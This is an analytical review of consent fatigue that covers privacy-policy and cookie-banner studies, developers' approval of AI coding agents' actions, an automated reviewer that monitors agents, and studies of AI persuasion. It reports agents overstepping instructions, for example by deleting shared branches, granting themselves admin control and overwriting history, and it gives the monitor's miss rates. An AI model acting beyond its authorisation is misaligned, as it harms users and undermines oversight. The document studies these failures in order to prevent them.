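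Two larger polls covered more representative groups. Eurobarometer's *The General Data Protection Regulation* (2019) reports a survey of 27,524 people across the European Union. The German internet industry association eco (2026) commissioned a YouGov poll of 2,234 adults in Germany. In that poll, 43% said they normally don't read privacy policies at all, and 8% said they usually read them in full.

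| Reason for not reading, or not reading in full | Plaut and Bartlett | Eurobarometer | eco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too long | Nearly a third | 66% | 66% |
| Hard to understand | Very few | 31% | 34% |
| Must agree anyway | Nearly a fifth | Not reported | 55% |
| Trust in the provider, or its reputation | About 13% | Not reported | 12% |

Hardly any of the students complained about difficult language, but around a third of people in each poll did. The students were better educated than most people, and the polls probably offered a list of answers to choose from. Either could explain the difference.

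Length is the most common complaint in all three studies, but it is a separate problem from the number of notices. Someone who received one 8,000-word policy a year could reasonably call it too long. Neither poll reports how many people blamed the number of notices.

In Eurobarometer surveys, the share of European internet users who said they read at least part of privacy statements fell by 7 points between 2015 and 2019, to 60%. Complaints that the statements were unclear also fell by 7 points, so harder language doesn't seem to explain the decline. A growing number of notices might explain it, especially since the GDPR took effect in 2018, but the surveys didn't measure how many notices people saw.

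### What people claim and what they do

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invented a social network called NameDrop and asked 543 undergraduates to sign up, so that they could compare what users say with what they do. 74% of the students chose a "quick join" option that let them accept the privacy policy without opening it. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which takes about half an hour to read. All the students then saw the terms of service, which take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them.

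The terms of service for the site NameDrop said that it could share users' data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and that users would hand over their first-born child as payment. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% of the students in their study missed these clauses and 93% agreed to the terms. Many described such policies as a nuisance that kept them from using the site. Students who felt more overloaded by information were also less likely to read terms of service. This fits the idea that people stop reading because they get too many requests, although one very long document can also make people feel overloaded.

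*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) repeated the exercise with 500 Americans aged 50 or over. This time the terms required users to give up a kidney, and 417 people accepted them. Only four mentioned the kidney when the researchers asked about their concerns. The researchers infer that the other 496 probably didn't notice the clause. That number may be a little too high, because some of the 83 people who rejected the terms may have noticed it, and others could have taken it for a joke.

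Of the 500 participants, 388 accepted the privacy policy without opening it. Later in the survey, the researchers asked participants whether they often joined sites like this without reading the terms. They classed 242 people as doing so often or sometimes, 185 as doing neither, and 73 as unclear. Even if everyone in the other two groups had skipped the policy, at least 73 of the 185 must have skipped it too, which is very close to what they said they didn't usually do.

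Participants also overestimated their reading time. They said they had spent more than 16 minutes on the privacy policies of Facebook and Instagram when they joined. On NameDrop, the 112 people who opened the policy spent an average of 70 seconds on it. People may take more care with a real website than with a mock one in a paid survey, but that probably doesn't account for a fourteenfold difference.

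One participant wrote, "I know I should (read) but sometimes I'm too busy, or just lazy." People who think they should read have a motive to exaggerate how much they do, a tendency survey researchers call social desirability bias. An admission like this one is therefore more believable than a claim to read carefully, and surveys probably understate how often people agree without reading.

Bias in the reasons people give is harder to correct for, because researchers can't check them with a timer. Habit is a particular problem because someone who clicked without thinking had no reason to report, but may come up with a sensible one when a researcher asks. Only one of Ploug and Holm's eleven options let respondents say that they had no good reason and ought to read the conditions.

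Plaut and Bartlett suspected that students said "they're all the same" partly to save face. Students who used iTunes answered an average of only two out of six questions about its terms correctly. Of all the students, 61% said that click-through agreements do not authorise sellers to collect and share customers' information, although such agreements commonly do. People who know so little about the terms cannot judge whether the agreements are all the same.

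Still, people don't seem to invent all their reasons. In a second experiment, Plaut and Bartlett had 257 students register for a mock music website. Many saw a note before the agreement that contradicted one of the common beliefs, for example by presenting the terms as unique, and some saw a short summary instead of the full text. These changes increased reading. If the beliefs were only excuses, contradicting them should have made little difference, though an unusual note might attract attention whatever it said.

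### Developers on their own approvals

Between June and August 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who used AI agents. They then surveyed 115 practitioners about the patterns they had found. They recruited through professional contacts, social media and Reddit, so people with strong opinions about agents may be overrepresented. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate.

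Respondents also said they paid more attention when it mattered. For example, 76.6% reported checking more carefully when an agent asked to write files, delete them or gain higher privileges. These reports may be accurate, but Anthropic's testers might have described themselves the same way, and they refused only about one dangerous command in seven.

The interviews help explain how users become less careful. One practitioner worried about permissions at first but kept seeing similar requests and eventually "stopped caring". Another found it exhausting to read and approve each one. A third, with three hours to deliver some work, reported reading nothing and shipping the result once it passed a test.

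Accounts like these led Salerno and colleagues to suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. But trust also matters. In their survey, 57.0% said that trust in the tool or its maker made them more willing to approve a request, and 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely after it had proved reliable.

One person can have all of these reasons at once. The practitioner who stopped caring also said there were too many requests to go through, and paid less attention when the agent had worked well several times or was running in a controlled environment. Unlike boredom, a sandbox is a good reason not to read every command. Even the user may be unable to say which reason led to a particular approval.

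*From Delegation to Action Approval* also reports a survey of 203 developers, conducted in August and September 2026. Of these, 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. So developers took some account of risk, although 21% is still a lot for files this sensitive.

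Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% versus 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much the developers used agents. Perhaps people who know the risks rely on other protection, such as watching the agent's output and stepping in when necessary, which more than half of the developers said they did.

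The researchers didn't ask why developers approved actions without close review, and they accept that doing so can be reasonable when an action is familiar or low-risk. They leave the hypothesis that people look less closely as requests pile up to future studies. They also had trouble verifying that their respondents were real. One submission they discarded contained an answer that began, "A strong survey response would be:". They discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, many because someone had finished implausibly fast.

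### Why the reasons matter

Some philosophers think that unread consent can be valid because people are entitled to remain ignorant. Chomanski and Lauwaert (2023), in *Online consent*, argue that typical internet users plausibly exercise this right when they click "I agree" without reading, so we should presume their consent is valid. But this is partly a claim about what users are thinking, and the surveys support it for only some of them. It fits a customer who trusts a bank or a developer who relies on a sandbox, but not someone who clicks out of habit and never decided to stay ignorant.

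People who say they agree because the terms are all the same have made a kind of judgment, even if it is badly informed. Their agreement could plausibly cover the ordinary terms they expect, but not extreme terms they have no reason to expect.

The 55% of Germans in eco's poll who assume they must agree anyway have a different complaint. Their consent is doubtful because they see no real alternative, and they still wouldn't have one if they read the policies or received half as many. If this is the main reason people click through privacy notices, consent fatigue is a secondary problem with those notices.

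Developers can refuse an agent's command much more easily, but the practitioner with three hours to deliver was also under pressure. That pressure came from the deadline, not the agent, so the usual rule against undue influence by the party seeking consent doesn't obviously apply. The approvals could still be hollow, because the practitioner had no time to judge the commands. If one of those commands wiped a database, whoever set the deadline would deserve some of the blame.

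## Trials of fewer, different or automated requests

People complain that consent requests are unclear and too frequent. Designers can write clearer requests, lawmakers can require fewer, and software can answer them for the user. But a remedy can prevent harm without restoring consent. For example, a nightly backup protects a developer who approves every command unread, but it doesn't make the developer consider the commands more carefully.

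### Obeying a warning without understanding it

Google later redesigned the SSL warning that Chrome users clicked through about 70% of the time in 2013. In the 2015 paper *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues explain that they mainly wanted people to understand where the threat came from, which data was at risk, and how likely a false alarm was. If that failed, they wanted people at least to turn back.

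The old text was about certificates and operating systems. The new warning was titled "Your connection is not private" and had one sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit card details. On a standard readability formula, the old text scored at an eleventh-grade level and the new one between sixth and seventh grade.

Felt and colleagues used short surveys to test the new text and the warnings of four browsers, and received 7,537 responses. Slightly more people identified the source of the threat with the new text, but comprehension was poor for every warning. The researchers say they failed to write a warning that people understood well, partly because experts recommend keeping warnings short and simple but also describing the risk in detail.

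The new design had much more effect on what people did. It made the button for turning back bright blue and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this "opinionated design", meaning that even people who don't read the warning can see which option the browser recommends. After Google released the design, people turned back at 62% of warnings, up from 37%.

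This probably prevented a lot of harm, but it did little for informed choice. Many of the additional people presumably turned back because of the blue button. A cookie banner with a bright "Accept all" button and a hidden "Reject" link uses the same technique, which regulators call manipulation. But someone who turns back from a website without thinking gives no new permission, so steering people towards refusal can be a reasonable safeguard even when it doesn't improve their judgment.

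The 62% figure also includes false alarms, so some people turned away from safe websites. This would be a bigger problem for a coding agent, because nearly all of its commands are harmless. If the approval box pushed developers towards "No", they would lose a lot of useful work and might turn the prompts off.

### Putting the consequence on the screen

Hossain and colleagues tested a prompt with the consequence spelled out, and it cut approvals of harmful requests from 55% to 24%. That prompt is a better candidate for restoring consent.

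Their prompt first quotes the user's original instruction, then shows the exact file and recipient, and then gives one statement that connects the earlier steps to the pending one. In the invoice example, the statement is that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. The user still has to judge whether this breaks the instruction. The information comes from a separate program that records what the agent does and ignores how the agent describes it.

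Participants also understood more with the new prompt, answering 82% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 57% with the conventional one. Their confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right. Better understanding and fewer harmful approvals are consistent with the new prompt helping people judge the requests.

However, the median decision took 33 seconds with the new prompt instead of 16, and participants rated the workload at 43 points instead of 27. At that speed, sixty approvals would take the developer 33 minutes a day instead of 16.

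The longer prompt takes an extra 17 seconds, or about $0.17 of working time, and catches about 31 more of every 100 harmful requests. Under the earlier model of when reading is worthwhile, if one request in 1,000 is harmful, the longer prompt is worthwhile only when approving a harmful request would cost more than about $550. If one in 20 is harmful, that threshold drops to about $11. So a consequence statement makes sense before an agent sends a file outside the company, but makes little sense before it runs `npm test`. Nobody has tested whether the statement still helps after sixty requests, since each participant saw only twelve.

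When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the consequence statement, the same number as with a plain log of events. In a separate test without participants, the monitoring software detected 89% of 120 violations. If the software misses a violation in real use, the user may see a reassuring prompt for a harmful action.

Hossain and colleagues also let the software block actions itself. For one agent, this cut the share of test runs with harmful effects from 43.3% to 5.0%. This result isn't directly comparable with those for human reviewers, but it suggests that someone who cared only about preventing harm might not ask the user at all.

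### Making consent harder to give

Frischmann and Rajtmajer, who want firms to prove that people understood the terms, report two preliminary experiments. They say the results show that comprehension checks are feasible, and they identify five contexts where the case for them is strong.

A check on every request would add to the load that makes people careless. If each check took one minute, McDonald and Cranor's average user, who visited 1,462 websites in a year, would spend about 24 hours on checks and would still have to read the policies. People might also learn to pass the checks without thinking about the decision.

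A comprehension check can show that someone is informed, but even people who pass honestly may soon stop considering each request. The students in the app store experiment had passed a quiz on the risky permissions and still worried about those permissions at the end, but they refused them less often as the experiment went on.

Checks could work better if they were rare. For example, a coding agent might ask the developer to type a database's name before the agent deletes it. A developer who is asked once a month will probably think about the deletion, but one who is asked sixty times a day will soon type the names by reflex.

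In *Consent as Friction*, Guggenberger gives a different reason for making consent difficult. He considers user control over data a failed idea and would use consent requirements to make harmful business models unprofitable. His main target is personalised advertising, for which large platforms have long collected data by making people agree to it in their standard terms.

In July 2023, the European Court of Justice ruled that Meta's terms of service were not an adequate legal basis for using personal data to target ads. Guggenberger explains that a platform relying on consent must now offer a real alternative, if necessary for a small fee. Users can withdraw their consent at any time, and the platform must ask again before using the data for a new purpose. He thinks these requirements may make consent so hard to obtain and keep that platforms switch to contextual advertising, which depends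 on the page's content rather than on who is reading it.

He also cites American laws on biometric data, such as fingerprints and scans of faces. Illinois and Texas require companies to get consent before collecting it, and several leading technology companies have held back facial recognition products as a result. Companies that give up a practice no longer need to ask anyone to agree to it.

This remedy reduces harm without making the remaining agreements any more thoughtful. Showing another banner costs a firm almost nothing, while each visitor spends several seconds answering it. If the law makes consent only slightly harder to obtain, firms may just show longer dialogs, much as Schermer and his co-authors predicted. Guggenberger's approach therefore works only if the requirements are expensive enough that firms stop asking. A legislature could instead ban the practice, but he considers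 his approach a pragmatic alternative where democratic control of data is out of reach.

### One answer for every website

Another option is to let people answer once in their browser, which then tells each website what they chose. In the cookie banner experiment by Farronato and colleagues, participants took an average of 7.34 seconds to deal with a neutral banner and visited 53 sites in a week. If every site showed a banner, participants would spend about six and a half minutes a week on banners, worth about $4 at $36 an hour.

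Farronato and colleagues estimate that a single browser-level choice would be worth $3.70 per user per week more than the best site-by-site banner, nearly all of it from the time saved. Replacing current American banners with the best design would be worth only $0.60, and making it clear what happens when someone closes a banner would add another $0.20. The $3.70 is probably too high for today's web, since many sites don't show a banner. In the study, 62.4% of participants said they preferred browser-level tools.

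A single setting would prevent people from giving different answers on different websites, as 30.8% of participants did with the neutral banner. The researchers' model suggests that even these people would gain overall, because they value the time saved more than the tailored answers. For everyone else, the setting would mostly record the answer they were already giving.

A browser setting could also produce better consent than the banners it replaces. People can choose it when they aren't trying to read an article, and they may think harder about a decision that will apply everywhere. The benefit depends on what they choose. People can refuse all tracking without knowing much about a website, but accepting all tracking covers companies they have never heard of and purposes nobody has described, so it resembles the blanket consent that worries critics of biobanks. A setting that allowed websites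 to count visitors but not to build advertising profiles would have clearer limits.

The calculation in dollars doesn't measure consent. The best banner in the model treats people who close it as having accepted all cookies, although many participants thought closing it meant rejecting them. This default does best because people in the model benefit from cookies on average. A website could therefore make its visitors better off while recording agreements that many of them never gave.

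### Europe's attempt to reduce cookie banners

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting people make consent choices in their browser, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. The Commission aimed to "limit consent fatigue" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A new Article 88b of the GDPR would have required websites to accept automated signals of people's choices and to respect those signals once technical standards were ready.

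The privacy group noyb and 18 other signatories supported the idea. According to noyb's *Open Letter*, people would set their preferences once and then rarely see another banner. The letter points out that California and many other American states already require websites to honour such signals.

The proposal had large gaps. The digital rights organisation EDRi, quoted by RTÉ, complained that the signal would apply only after two years and would not cover many media sites. The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback* explains that publishers could have ignored a refusal from the browser and asked the user again.

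It also reports a concern among Polish diplomats that browser signals could give the largest technology companies a competitive advantage. This objection is serious because a few companies make most people's browsers. If a blue button can change how millions of people respond to a security warning, the design of one privacy setting could also change their choices about advertising. Browser-level choice would need rules about neutral design at least as much as cookie banners do.

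On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, agreed on a negotiating position that omits Article 88b. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the governments would instead list six purposes for which websites don't need consent, including measuring advertisements chosen to match the page. If a visitor refuses cookies for other purposes, the site would have to wait four months before asking again.

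*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany and France warned that the Commission's plan could hurt the European economy. Germany still voted against the Council's position, along with Austria and Estonia, partly because it thought a three-month wait was long enough. noyb blames lobbying by the tracking industry for the removal of Article 88b.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must first adopt its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, and then the two sides must negotiate a final text. Parliament could still try to restore the browser signal.

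The Council's list of exemptions would cut the number of banners by removing the need for consent to some uses of data. In effect, lawmakers would decide that those uses are acceptable whether or not the visitor agrees. This would not directly make anyone's agreement more thoughtful, and Rudl notes that it would make some tracking easier. But if the exempted uses are harmless, a larger share of the remaining requests would be worth reading.

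The four-month wait would protect people who want to refuse. If someone accidentally accepts one banner in twenty, a site that asks every week and keeps any permission it gets would have a 93% chance of getting permission within a year. With a four-month wait, the site could ask only three times a year, and the chance would drop to 14%. The six-month wait in the Commission's version would lower it to 10%. These figures treat each mistake as independent, but they show how repeated requests can record consent from people who still want to refuse.

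The wait wouldn't help with the first banner on each new site, however, and most people's browsing would still involve many of those.

### How an automated reviewer reads instructions

Approval requests have changed faster in coding agents than in cookie law. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated reviewer checks most of the riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting other computers. The agent can read files without the reviewer's approval. It can also edit files inside the project, where developers can usually inspect and reverse the changes.

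Anthropic explains that the reviewer treats anything the agent does beyond the user's instructions as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine. The reviewer should also treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to start fixing things.

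In another case, someone at Anthropic asked for an account that could only read billing information, and the agent tried to create one with full administrative control. The reviewer blocked this because it went far beyond the request.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes these so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something. The company also tried a version that received only the actions. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for because it couldn't tell when a user had accepted the danger.

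In early 2026, Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real overstepping actions, and it missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but treated it as something the user had consented to. For instance, when a user said "Clean up the PR", referring to a set of proposed code changes, the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history on a shared server, which the user had never mentioned. In other cases, it relied on a single earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

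This is close to what Ploug and Holm feared from habit, where people apply an old answer to a new question. Here, though, the software reuses the answer, and the user may never learn that there was a question. Automated review thus solves the problem of tired users, but the software has to interpret whether their earlier answers apply to the new question.

The best evidence from real use is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, in which serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode than under manual approval (2.4% against 6.3%). The same was true at every other severity level Anthropic tested. The comparison is more relevant to consent than a simple count of accidents because it excludes harm that users had asked for. But users chose their own mode, which may account for some of the difference, and the comparison doesn't cover harmless actions that users never authorised.

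Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. Auto mode still seems likely to protect the many people who don't.

### Whether the approval is the user's

When an automated reviewer approves a command, it isn't obvious that anyone has consented to it. The answer depends on why the reviewer approved.

If the developer writes "delete the test database" and the reviewer lets the agent delete it, the developer has clearly consented by giving the instruction. The reviewer only checked that the command matched it, much as a bank clerk compares the signature on a cheque with the one on file without consenting to the payment on the customer's behalf. An instruction like this may be better evidence of consent than a click, because the developer had to think about the database to mention it.

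Suppose the developer writes "get the tests passing" without mentioning packages, and the agent asks to install a package the tests require. If the reviewer approves because most developers would say yes, it is predicting consent. A neighbour who borrows your ladder because he thinks you would agree may be right, but you still haven't given permission. Doctors sometimes have to act on such a guess because the patient is unconscious, but the developer may well be at the keyboard and able to answer.

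Still, people who delegate a task usually expect the other party to fill in the details. If the developer chose auto mode knowing it would allow ordinary steps, that choice probably covers the package, as Llewellyn's blanket assent covers ordinary terms. The reviewer's prediction then helps work out what the developer delegated, but it doesn't create a permission the developer never gave.

Some designs rely much more heavily on prediction. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, five predict suitable rules from context, such as the user's request, instead of asking users to state any. Another predicts rules from a few of the user's past decisions.

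A system that perfectly predicted the clicks of Anthropic's testers would have approved most of the dangerous commands. To match what people want, it would have to predict what they would say after thinking about the request. Approval logs don't record that, so a reviewer trained on them could learn to reproduce hollow approvals.

Blocking an action is different because it gives nobody permission to do anything. Anthropic's reviewer is supposed never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside party. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. This safeguard doesn't depend on guessing what the user wants. A user could still reasonably object to a tool that overrules them too often, but a mistaken approval may expose a company's passwords, which is worse than the time lost to a mistaken block.

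So an automated reviewer can refuse actions without the user's consent, but the user has consented to its approvals only if they follow from the user's instructions or decision to delegate. Users often make that decision with little thought. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, users who had never chosen a mode received a notice about the change. Someone who read it and kept working has plausibly delegated routine approvals, but someone who dismissed it out of habit has not, even though auto mode may protect them better than the approval prompts did.

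Users who delegate approval also need some idea of what the reviewer will allow. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and automated reviewers that offer little transparency or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that needed permission, and they found no way to approve any in advance. In its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they couldn't set permissions for the browser at all. Claude Code is more open, since users can list and change the reviewer's default rules. But a developer who has read the rule "don't send internal data outside" still has to trust a model to decide what counts as "internal".

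Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in 21 academic systems: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that gives the same result every time. None fully achieved all three. Rules in ordinary language are easy to write but leave room for interpretation, while rules that a program can apply exactly tend to be harder to write.

### Asking only about doubtful actions

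An automated reviewer could also decide which requests deserve the user's attention. This would tackle the dilution that makes reading prompts so unrewarding.

Anthropic published error rates for its two-stage reviewer. A quick first check flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overstepping ones. A slower second check looked only at the flagged actions. After both checks, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of overstepping ones. The table shows what would happen if an agent took 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the software asked the user about each flagged action instead of blocking it. As in the earlier model, reading a prompt costs $0.20 and reveals half of the harm.

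| Which actions the user sees | Prompts | Share of prompts that are harmful | Harmful actions the user never sees | Reading pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 1% | 0 | $40 |
| Those flagged by the first check | About 93 | 10% | 0.7 | $4 |
| Those flagged by both checks | About 12 | 68% | 1.7 | $0.60 |

With both checks, the user would see about one prompt for every 80 actions, and most of those prompts would deserve a refusal. People tend to find targets more reliably when they are common, so the user should also catch a larger share of the harmful actions they are asked about. However, one or two harmful actions would go ahead without the user seeing them. The first check alone would let fewer through, but the user would have to answer almost eight times as many prompts.

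These figures are only illustrative, because the error rates come from two different sets of actions and the share of harmful actions is invented. Claude Code also differs somewhat from the table, because when the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route and only sometimes asks the user directly. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Amazon's Kiro is closer to the table, since its reviewer refers some actions to the user.

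Fewer prompts may not be enough to make people careful. The rule-writers in Yan's experiment were no more careful with the prompts that remained, perhaps because they trusted their rules to deal with the danger. Users of an automated reviewer could easily trust it in the same way. A prompt that explained why the reviewer had flagged the request might prevent this. The consequence statement that Hossain and colleagues designed would fit well there, because a developer can spare 33 seconds for each of twelve prompts much more easily than for each of a thousand.

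## Whether volume empties consent before persuasion does

In most of the evidence so far, people agreed to commands that agents proposed or banners that websites showed, without anyone trying to persuade them. On the rival view, consent fails only when an AI system becomes persuasive enough to produce it, so these agreements should have been safe. To compare the two views, we also need to know what persuasive AI can now do.

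### Reasons changed and reasons unused

A persuader changes the reasons a person acts on. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction but notes that researchers disagree about where the boundary lies in practice.

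Persuasion in Simon's sense doesn't threaten consent. A patient who refuses an operation, then changes their mind after hearing the surgeon's case, has probably given better consent than one who agreed at once. Persuasion spoils consent when the persuader lies or hides something, or when the listener can't weigh what they hear.

People who approve requests out of routine keep the reasons they had but don't consult them. By the end of the app store experiment, the students accepted more risky permissions but still worried about them. If someone had persuaded them that the permissions were harmless, they should have worried less. So one rough test for persuasion is to ask people about the action later, when they have time to think. Someone who was persuaded will probably defend it, at least for a while, but someone who approved by reflex may be surprised to learn that they allowed it.

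### How persuasive AI is now

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions about 5 percentage points more than elite debaters did, and 6 points more than professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

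In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people mostly couldn't tell when a persuader's claims were false.

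Persuasion and volume are not clearly separate here. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, more than anyone could check in that time. The people it talked to were in a similar position to Solove's web user, who has too many notices to read. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the long, rapid messages may have left people less chance to argue back.

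The AI systems' effect on opinions had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received a new £1, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

AI persuasion looks much weaker when nobody has arranged the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

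Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero. A broader three-question scale showed a small effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. Timing explains part of the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended. But even among people who had an opening for the covert argument in the last 24 hours, its effect was less than a third as large as the open conversation's.

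Four in ten people never received the covert message because the chatbot didn't mention basic income in any of their conversations, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy.

Both studies measured opinions or donations, not whether anyone's consent was valid. Donating is the closest of these to consent, since it changes who may spend the money. But the size of a donation doesn't show whether the donor was moved by accurate facts about the charity, which leave consent valid, or by an invented statistic, which may invalidate it.

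### Three meanings of "before"

The claim that a high volume of requests makes consent hollow before persuasion does could mean that volume does so earlier in time, at a lower level of AI capability, or at lower stakes.

Hollow consent long predates persuasive AI. Shoppers were already skipping software licences in 2007, and developers now answer dozens of prompts from AI agents a day. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) reviews the studies in which AI systems persuaded better than human experts and finds no evidence of comparable persuasion in the real world. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) rates today's systems between a median person and a median professional in persuasiveness, mainly because their effects outside the laboratory look small. This may change, since CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that American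 political campaigns are experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters.

Hollow consent preceded persuasion by AI, but not persuasion in general. Courts were setting aside agreements obtained through undue influence long before consent banners existed. Nor was volume the only cause of hollow consent. Long documents, a lack of alternatives and low expectations of danger all contributed, and the number of requests may have been a minor factor in some settings.

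Tadepalli recalls that in 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Making consent hollow through the volume of requests requires even less capability. A cookie banner has no persuasive ability, and a very simple program can show a dialog box sixty times.

However, an agent has to be fairly capable before people let it propose sixty commands a day. A bad agent would get many refusals, and its users would soon stop using it or watch it closely. A good one makes few mistakes, and people tend to miss harmful requests more often when such requests are rare. So as agents improve, approval could become more hollow even if they never get better at arguing.

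The threshold for persuasive capability is also unclear. Google DeepMind (2026) has an exploratory one for "harmful manipulation", but it is meant to identify models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in severely harmful ways. A model could fall well short of that and still trick one customer into a bad contract. Leading models also differ in persuasiveness, so general capability is an unreliable guide to when a model would cross such a threshold. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven tested and xAI's Grok was the least.

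The best case for a threshold is an analogy in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult convincing a child to act against the child's own interest. A child's agreement often doesn't count because the child can't weigh what the adult says. If an AI system were as far ahead of adults as adults are of children, an adult's agreement might not count either. The people in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues weren't that helpless, since 48% of those who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI system and about half did not.

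Even when requests are few, an AI can invalidate consent through ordinary dishonesty, without being superhumanly persuasive. A clumsy lie is enough if the listener believes it, and people in these experiments were poor at spotting false claims. The volume of requests still comes first in the sense that it can make consent hollow without any persuasive skill.

People probably stop judging trivial requests first, because those are least worth reading. This partly supports critics of the thesis, since if volume makes consent hollow only where consent hardly matters, it may not matter much that it does so before persuasion. The evidence on persuasion doesn't cover high stakes either. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their donation results may not hold for large gifts or for voting, and Linch thinks they overstate a result that concerned fractions of a pound.

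### A steep start and a long slope

Three findings bear on whether there is a point at which repeated requests empty consent. In brain scans, the response to a warning dropped sharply the second time people saw it. In the app store experiment, each repeat of an unchanging warning cut the odds of refusing a risky app by a little under 3%. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

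These findings are based on different measures, but they roughly fit one pattern. People stop looking closely almost at once, then gradually become less likely to refuse. How well they do at any moment depends heavily on their starting level, which depends on past habits and whether they expect danger.

In the app store model, a typical student began with an 89% chance of refusing (log-odds of 2.08), while the testers' early refusal rate was 17% (log-odds of about −1.59). The students' log-odds fell by 0.027 per warning, so a student would have to see about 136 unchanging warnings to become as careless as the testers were early on. At sixty prompts a day, that would take a little over two days, ignoring any recovery overnight. This is only an illustration, because it extends the slope well beyond the 71 warnings that the average student saw. Still, it shows that earlier exposure could have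 produced the testers' low starting rate. They might equally have been careless from their first prompt, and the data can't separate these explanations.

The averages don't show whether each person stops reading abruptly or gradually. The difference matters because the law usually has to treat consent as either valid or not. If people stop abruptly, each person's approvals become hollow at a specific moment, even if nobody else can see it. If they stop gradually, any line between valid and hollow consent is partly arbitrary.

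Persuasion doesn't show an obvious threshold either. Across the groups that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, persuasive effect rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the number of claims. Velez and colleagues studied repeated exposure over weeks, comparing users by how many openings for persuasion their earlier conversations had offered. The top third had 2.4 times as many covertly persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. Even the top third averaged fewer than two such conversations, so we can infer little about the effect of fifty.

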